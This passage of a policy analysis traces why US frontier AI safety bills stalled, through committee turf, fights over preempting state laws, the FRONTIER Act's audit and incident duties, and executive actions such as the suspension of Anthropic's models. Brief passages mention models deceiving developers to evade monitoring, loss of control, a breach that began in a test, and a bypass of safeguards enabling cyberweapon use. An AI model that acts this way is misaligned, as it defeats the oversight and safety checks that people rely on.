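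Investigations can also cause disputes over access. The House Intelligence Committee had no part in the interviews scheduled for 1 and 2 December with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that reached China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the committee's top Democrat, Jim Himes, blamed its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) likewise describes a complaint by Democrats against Republicans. The dispute was at least partly partisan, although it looks like one over committee territory.

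### Did referral stop the bills?

Ten of the sixteen safety proposals in the earlier table have known bill numbers. Four of them got a markup, each from a single committee, but none of the four got a floor vote. Mitt Romney's bill had only about two weeks before the Congress ended.

Three more bills each went to a committee with clear authority over it, but none had received a markup by late 2026. S. 2938 had been with Senate Commerce for about 14 months and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with House Education and Workforce for about 18. The AI Kill Switch Act had been with House Homeland Security for only four months, and the House was away for much of that time. There is no public sign that another committee's claim held up any of the three.

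That leaves two broad bills, the American Leadership in AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Overlapping committee claims could plausibly have been a major obstacle for these two, though nobody has shown that they were. Such claims can therefore explain at most two of the ten failures. The more common problem was a chair who didn't schedule a markup.

This count probably understates the effect of committee rivalry, because sponsors change their plans to avoid it. Obernolte and Trahan split up their draft after facing the prospect of taking it through eight committees. Other members may have dropped a provision, or never written it, because it would have brought in a hostile chair. Committee jurisdiction also matters when leaders decide what to add to must-pass bills. A safety measure would probably have needed Cruz's agreement, just as the chip export measures needed Tim Scott's. But Cruz would have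 had this veto even if Commerce had sole jurisdiction over AI, so it is not an effect of committee rivalry.

### The proposal for a new committee

Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, which a chamber would create specifically for that subject alongside its permanent committees. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Thune and Schumer on 9 September 2026 to create one for the next Congress, and Luján made a similar request two weeks later. Luján wanted the committee to hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees. His letter didn't say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

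The idea of a select committee on AI became an issue in the Senate Democrats' leadership election after the midterms. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who hadn't endorsed either candidate, wrote to both of them, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. "The U.S. Senate is acting too slowly," wrote Hickenlooper (2026). He wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for third-party evaluations of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. He wrote that a select committee "could complement the work of our other relevant committees" while keeping attention on AI.

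Van Hollen replied on 22 November that he preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers. He promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days as leader and said the new body would not take over the existing committees' legislative work. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also endorsed a joint body in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which focuses on the danger of automating AI research.

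The current and future chairs were less enthusiastic about the select committee. Cruz said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," but he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted "to see the specifics" and know which topics the committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who will probably chair the Senate's health and labor committee, said Democrats had to make AI a priority however they approached it, but didn't endorse the new committee.

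House Democrats had a similar dispute, mostly in private. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues describe. This is the most direct evidence of committee rivalry, but it concerns the next Congress, so it can't explain why bills failed in this one.

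Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He hadn't taken a position on a new committee, although his spokeswoman said he was working closely with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda. The House can create a select committee by majority vote when it adopts its rules in January, but opponents in the Senate could filibuster the resolution to create one.

Hickenlooper and Luján already sit on Commerce, the Senate committee with the best claim to AI, so they aren't simply seeking a role in AI policy. The obvious weakness of their proposals is that a committee that only complements the others couldn't make Cruz or Guthrie hold a markup. It could hold hearings and write recommendations, but Schumer's forums and the House task force also did that. A committee with power over bills would be more useful, but the chairs would have much more reason to oppose it.

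Van Hollen also endorsed a change to Senate rules that would give some bipartisan bills a faster route to the floor. The change would have done little for the stricter frontier bills, because it applies only to bills a committee has approved and would require a two-thirds vote for final passage.

### Homeland security after 2001

Congress faced a larger version of this problem when President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security in June 2002. The plan would move 22 agencies into the new department, and about a dozen House committees could claim jurisdiction over part of it. House leaders created a nine-member select committee under Dick Armey, the majority leader. They gave the permanent committees until 12 July to send in recommendations, and Armey's panel then decided what went into the bill. The House passed it on 26 July.

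The select committee worked quickly because it controlled the text and had the backing of the Speaker and the president. It couldn't settle disagreements in the Senate, where the bill stalled over job protections for the department's employees. The bill passed only after Republicans had won the midterm elections, and Bush signed it in November.

Congress had difficulty consolidating oversight of the Department of Homeland Security after creating it. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged each chamber to make one committee responsible. The House created a permanent Homeland Security Committee in 2005, but older committees kept much of the subject. Judiciary kept immigration, for example, and Transportation kept the Coast Guard. By 2013, a task force of the Aspen Institute and the Annenberg Public Policy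 Center counted more than 100 congressional bodies with some oversight of the department.

An AI committee modeled on Armey's could settle House committees' competing claims to the subject within weeks if the Speaker wanted a bill. None of the senators' proposals would give a committee that much power, and even Armey's committee could not have secured Senate votes or the president's signature.

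## The dispute over overriding state laws

Whichever committee controlled AI, Congress had to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. On one view, the safety bills failed because of this dispute. Republican leaders and much of the industry wanted any federal duties to preempt state laws, so that states could not add their own. Most Democrats, state officials and safety groups refused to give up state laws, especially in exchange for federal duties they considered weak. Neither side's bills passed because each side could block the other's.

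Consistent with this view, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, lobbied in June 2026 against a bipartisan House draft that it might otherwise have lobbied for. Its president, Liz Shuler, said the federation would welcome a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI, but called "any attempt to tie the hands of states" unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

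### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to the budget reconciliation bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was there and would have voted no.

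Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to override state AI laws, arguing that state regulation would hold back the market (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, Broadband Breakfast reports. A company generally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country.

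Cruz first had to get the moratorium past the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills. In June he rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, requiring any state that took the money to stop enforcing its AI laws. Democrats warned that this endangered the whole $42.5 billion broadband program. After the Senate parliamentarian asked for changes, Cruz said the condition applied only to a new fund of $500 million. On that reading, a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the new money.

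The measure's opponents had little in common politically. Attorneys general from both parties objected to it, more than 260 state legislators called it "reckless," and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Some opponents cared mostly about children's safety and others about states' rights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly and Congress had no national standard to offer instead.

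Marsha Blackburn was concerned about the moratorium's effect on a 2024 law in her state, Tennessee, that protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that almost any law that forced a company to change its product might fail this test, and the exemptions would then protect very little.

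Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed national ones, such as a children's online safety law. She then joined Maria Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium.

The 99 votes to strike the moratorium overstate the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike it after his compromise collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to go on record for a provision that was going to fail. The vote does show that the moratorium lacked a majority. The 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans to remove it, and at least that many had criticized it, including Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

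### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering using the annual defense bill to ban enforcement of state AI laws. President Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November, writing that the country needed "one Federal Standard" and that China would otherwise catch up.

The defense bill looked like a better vehicle for preemption because it was a must-pass bill and didn't have to satisfy the Byrd rule. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so its negotiators needed some Democratic support. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called preemption a "poison pill." Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense.

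Public Citizen objected that preemption would take away state protections "without putting any federal guardrails in place," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). It wanted federal rules to set a minimum standard. Later in November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preemption. Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed it.

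Scalise conceded on 2 December that the defense bill wasn't the right place for preemption and said leaders would look for another. The final text, published five days later, left it out. This time there was no vote on preemption, and leaders never released a full public draft. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. By March 2026, House leaders and the White House were hoping to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

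Neither of the 2025 attempts at preemption offered a frontier safety duty in return, so their defeat did not block a safety rule, but it did affect later bills. Republicans who wanted preemption had learned that they would have to make concessions to get it, which gave them a reason to negotiate over safety. Their opponents now distrusted any bill that mentioned state laws.

### The draft of June 2026

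In their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed binding duties on the largest developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used and deployed AI. In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have had the power to enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

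The transparency and audit duties, like the override of state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) points out. Without renewal, the states would have regained their powers on the same day the federal duties ended.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), supported the draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also backed it, argued that fifty different state laws would put the country behind China. But *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

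The draft quickly drew objections. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group, opposed its preemption clause. ARI had already started an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states had so often acted on technology when Congress had not.

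Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

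The lawmakers had a point, because developing a model is hard to separate from deploying it. A state law prohibiting chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, applies to a product in use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. The company could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. The draft tried to prevent this by expressly preserving state authority over deployment, but a judge would still have had to decide whether each law regulated development or deployment.

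### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part separately on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. It is the most detailed bipartisan attempt at a frontier AI safety law so far. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and it gives bigger companies more duties. The table is based on the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its revenue and AI spending figures are totals over the previous 36 months.

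| Developer | Extra conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the department; report risks from internal use of models |
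| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess safety continuously and report at least every six months |

A framework is a company's own plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, and it must meet the department's minimum requirements. The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its plan. The licensed organization that assesses a very large developer must judge whether the plan is good enough, which is harder. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. There is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk, so assessors have a lot of discretion.

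Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Companies would also have to report incidents in which nobody was hurt, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it wouldn't count, but loss of control has no such exception. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, even though it began in a test. Houchin cited that breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to the Office of Rep.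 Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Companies could get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations.

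The bill would also give companies some protection. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This limit could leave a serious gap if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power. The preemption clause might then stop states from imposing similar duties on the developers the federal law missed.

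The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, covering only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. But the three-year limit doesn't appear in the sponsors' summary, though critics of the bill still assumed in December that it applied. If the limit is gone, the bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft but might do so permanently.

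The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet but acknowledged that it might not fully please safety advocates or technology companies. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, and he told Saxena that the pieces of the original draft could be recombined for a December floor vote.

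### Trahan's revision

Trahan's outline of 19 November replaced this ceiling on state laws with a floor. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes as of 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan had not released the full text.

If a federal law matched the strictest state law, companies would face the same duties on the day it took effect, whether it was a floor or a ceiling. The two would differ only in who could respond to a new danger. A ceiling would require Congress to amend the law, while a floor would let California or New York respond within a year, and companies would have to comply with the new rules.

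This is why a ceiling's duration matters so much. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and one of the 203 signers, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." But Fiefia thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and a frontier model's risks nearly always do. His position leaves some room for a bargain if the ceiling covers only those risks.

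On the same panel, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that his industry wanted a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Butler's approach could give Schruers much of the uniformity he wants, but only until a state went further. A company planning a multibillion-dollar training run would want a guarantee that the uniformity would last.

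### Four possible packages

This section compares four simplified packages to see whether any deal was available. Strong duties are those in the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory audits, incident reports and emergency orders. Weak duties are those in the 2024 committee bills, under which a federal body would write standards and test models that developers volunteer. Preemption here means a ceiling on state frontier safety laws. The marks are judgments based on what each group said or did about similar proposals, and no group has voted on these exact packages.

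| Package | Industry groups | Republican leaders | Most Democrats | State officials | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong duties, preemption | Split | Split | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Strong duties, no preemption | Mostly no | No | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Weak duties, preemption | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weak duties, no preemption | Yes | Unclear | Split | Probably yes | Yes, as a first step |

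Proposals to combine strong duties with preemption divided industry and both parties. The Business Software Alliance and ITI supported the June draft, but the Washington Examiner reported that other industry groups opposed it. CCIA wasn't among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. Among Republican leaders, John Thune was negotiating a bill along these lines, while Mike Johnson wanted companies to police themselves. Three Democrats joined the June draft, but the party's AI commission rejected it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," so a stronger bill might have won him over.

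Cantwell and many other Democrats wanted enforceable federal duties that left stronger state laws in place. This approach would remove ARI's main objection to the June draft, and state officials would lose nothing. But Scalise said preemption of "bad local policies" was "really important," and CCIA wanted one standard. Trahan's floor falls into the same category because stricter state laws would survive. That may be why Obernolte hasn't endorsed it, although he could have other objections.

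Trump, Cruz and Scalise pushed in 2025 for preempting state laws without any new duties, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which CCIA welcomed. They would presumably also accept preemption with weak duties, such as a few voluntary programs. Democrats, state officials and safety groups fought both preemption attempts in 2025, and adding voluntary testing would be unlikely to change their minds.

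**Weak duties without preemption.** In October 2024, ITI and ARI organized the letter asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute. Less than two years later they took opposite sides on the June draft, which would have authorized the same body under its new name but added preemption. Republicans' position is less clear. Their leaders never scheduled floor votes on the House Science Committee's mostly mild bills of July 2026. Democrats had sponsored mild bills in 2024, but by late 2026 many wanted stronger ones, and most Senate Democrats had just voted against a data center bill they considered too weak.

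None of the four packages clearly satisfies everyone. The last one comes closest, but it wouldn't be a frontier AI safety law, because developers could decline to take part.

Three of the five groups in the table have no vote in Congress, though members listen to them. Even without them, Republican leaders could keep a bill with strong duties and no preemption off the floor, and the 47 Senate Democrats, more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster, could stop one with weak duties and preemption. If a real safety law was possible in this Congress, it was probably some version of strong duties with preemption, because the objections to that combination were partly about terms. Negotiators could have shortened or narrowed the preemption or strengthened the duties. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were discussing this kind of exchange in September before their talks stalled.

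### Did preemption stop the safety bills?

Leaving out preemption was not enough to advance a bill. S. 2938, the Energy Department testing bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has no preemption clause, and it got neither a markup nor a vote.

The stalling of S. 2938, which didn't offer preemption, is weaker evidence against the preemption view than it seems. If Republican leaders wanted preemption in exchange for new duties, a bill without it should have stalled, and S. 2938 was in the committee chaired by Cruz, the Senate's main advocate of preemption. But there is no public evidence that he ignored the bill for this reason, and he could just as easily have disliked its mandatory testing.

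The bills that failed in 2024 are a better test of whether the dispute over preemption blocked legislation. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, and the voluntary programs in the House Science Committee's bills would not have overridden any state law. Congress still did not pass those bills. The dispute therefore cannot explain the first two years of inaction, and an agreement on state laws in 2026 might not have been enough to pass a federal law.

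Preemption arguably also helped the safety bills, by giving companies more reason to accept federal duties and Republicans more reason to write them. Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and ITI would have been less likely to support the June draft if the draft had offered only audits and fines. Each new state law made a single national rule more valuable to companies, but it also made a deal harder to reach, because Democrats and safety groups had more to give up.

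The dispute damaged the June draft. ARI, the AFL-CIO and the ACLU all objected specifically to preemption, and Trahan later rewrote that part of the bill. The dispute probably reduced Democratic support for the FRONTIER Act. But the Democrats' commission also thought the draft was too weak, and the White House was wary of strict duties whether or not the bill overrode state laws. Reports of the Senate talks do not establish that state laws were the issue that stopped them, since the negotiators had other terms to settle.

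## Presidents who preferred executive action

Any deal on state laws and safety duties would also have needed the president's signature or a veto-proof majority. Joe Biden wanted safeguards on frontier models and Donald Trump mostly didn't, but both acted without Congress, through executive orders and agreements with companies.

A president can hold back legislation in three ways. If he acts on his own authority, members of Congress may feel less pressure to pass a law because the government already seems to be dealing with the problem. If he threatens to veto a bill, its supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If he says publicly that a law is unnecessary, members of his party may oppose it to stay in line with him.

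### Biden's commitments and order

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release with help from outside experts, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

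Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the safety test results. Willfully refusing to supply information under the 1950 law is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

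The order gave the department no power to make a developer fix a dangerous model or delay its release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The Center for American Progress counts only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in the order.

The AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced that November, couldn't compel anyone to do anything. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

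Biden asked Congress to legislate, but not very forcefully. When he signed his executive order on AI, he said Congress still needed to act, and he met Chuck Schumer's group of senators the next day. In his March 2024 State of the Union address, his specific request on AI was a ban on voice impersonation. His White House didn't publish a frontier safety bill.

The order probably did not take much pressure off Congress. Two of the four bills that committees approved in 2024 would have given the safety institute, or a similar center, a permanent basis in law, so the executive branch's work seems to have given legislators something to build on. But none of the four would have made permanent the reporting duty, which was the part of Biden's policy that bound frontier developers. The political scientist William Howell found in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents act alone more often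 when Congress is too divided to legislate. Biden's order may therefore have been more a result of congressional inaction than a cause of it.

The order may also have hurt the bills by associating AI safety with one party. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee found that senators split more along party lines once a president had taken up an issue, even when the issue had little to do with ideology. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order. The Senate Commerce Committee still approved the institute bill later that month. After Trump won the election, however, Republicans had little reason to write part of Biden's AI policy into law a few weeks before their own president took office.

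### Trump's campaign for a national standard

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended with it, because no statute specifically required the reports. Three days later he signed an order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." It opposed sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules, but it also said the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws.

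Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, was more aggressive toward the states but required nothing of AI developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money. Two White House advisers had to draft a bill to preempt state laws.

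These measures put some pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast reported that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law.

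Trump described the measures in this order as temporary, to last until Congress set a national standard, so the order is not a good example of executive action replacing legislation. He wanted Congress to pass a law that would limit state regulation, but the order included no request for one that would make frontier developers safer.

The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with nonbinding legislative recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework proposed barring states from regulating AI development or holding developers liable when other people used their models unlawfully. Its only recommendation on frontier risks was that the appropriate agencies understand and plan for possible national security concerns, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University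 research center. It also recommended against creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

CSET interpreted the framework as an opening move in a negotiation with Congress. Republicans began with different proposals. Two days before the framework came out, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft, the TRUMP AI AMERICA Act, that would have put a duty of care on AI developers and overridden only state laws that conflicted with it.

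### Voluntary review and a forced suspension

Trump nearly signed a stricter order in the spring. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of his next order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. He was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

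The order he did sign on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, made the review voluntary. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which were "covered frontier models." Developers could then submit those models for a review of up to 30 days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or permit.

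The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. In early August, officials met the main AI companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, but the government kept its rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

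By then the administration had already shown that it could impose requirements on AI companies, not just make requests. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

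The government and the company disagreed about how serious the danger was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make it work as a cyberweapon. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global reported.

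### The legal basis for the suspension

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export license requirement on a single company immediately and privately. The department had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

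Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. As Mayer Brown point out, the bill suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to control it.

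Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter stretched the law, because users who prompt the model never see its weights or code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible but doubts that it clearly covers remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

The department began easing the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June, before any court had settled the question. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help the government develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that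 OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved. The Center for American Progress argues that a review program is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that don't comply.

The suspension could have made a statute seem less urgent, since the president had stopped a model without one. But it also gave companies a reason to want a law. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent "statutory process," and Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set standards if Washington was going to switch models on and off. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the letter, would have provided such a process. In September Lori Trahan said she wanted safety handled publicly by the Commerce Department rather than "buried inside the national security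 apparatus," according to Roll Call.

### The "hoax" posts and the White House accord

Trump made his strongest statements against regulation on 14 September 2026, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their own products. In posts on Truth Social, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX," Solender reported. He also argued that executive power made new laws unnecessary. According to Roll Call, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies."

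Two weeks later he took a more conciliatory approach, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies committed to controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

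Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary, though regulators or investors might sue a company for deceiving them if it broke its promises. The accord overlaps with the FRONTIER Act on audits, but its four commitments don't include reporting incidents to the government or let any official suspend a model. On the same day, Trump signed a separate order that put no duties on companies. It told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and asked for a draft legal definition within 60 days.

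Talks on a Senate safety bill had already stalled by the day Trump signed the accord, though the accord could have given hesitant senators another reason to wait.

### What the instruments required

The table shows what each president's main measures required and how they could end. The safety institute illustrates how easily an administration can change an executive body. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), it is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

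| Measure | Date | What it required | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023 | No legal duty; companies promised testing and security | A company could stop complying |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Developers above the threshold had to report training, security and test results | Revocation by any president; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | No duty on developers; companies could volunteer models | The administration could reorganize or close it |
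| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No duty on developers; set priorities for agencies | A president could replace it |
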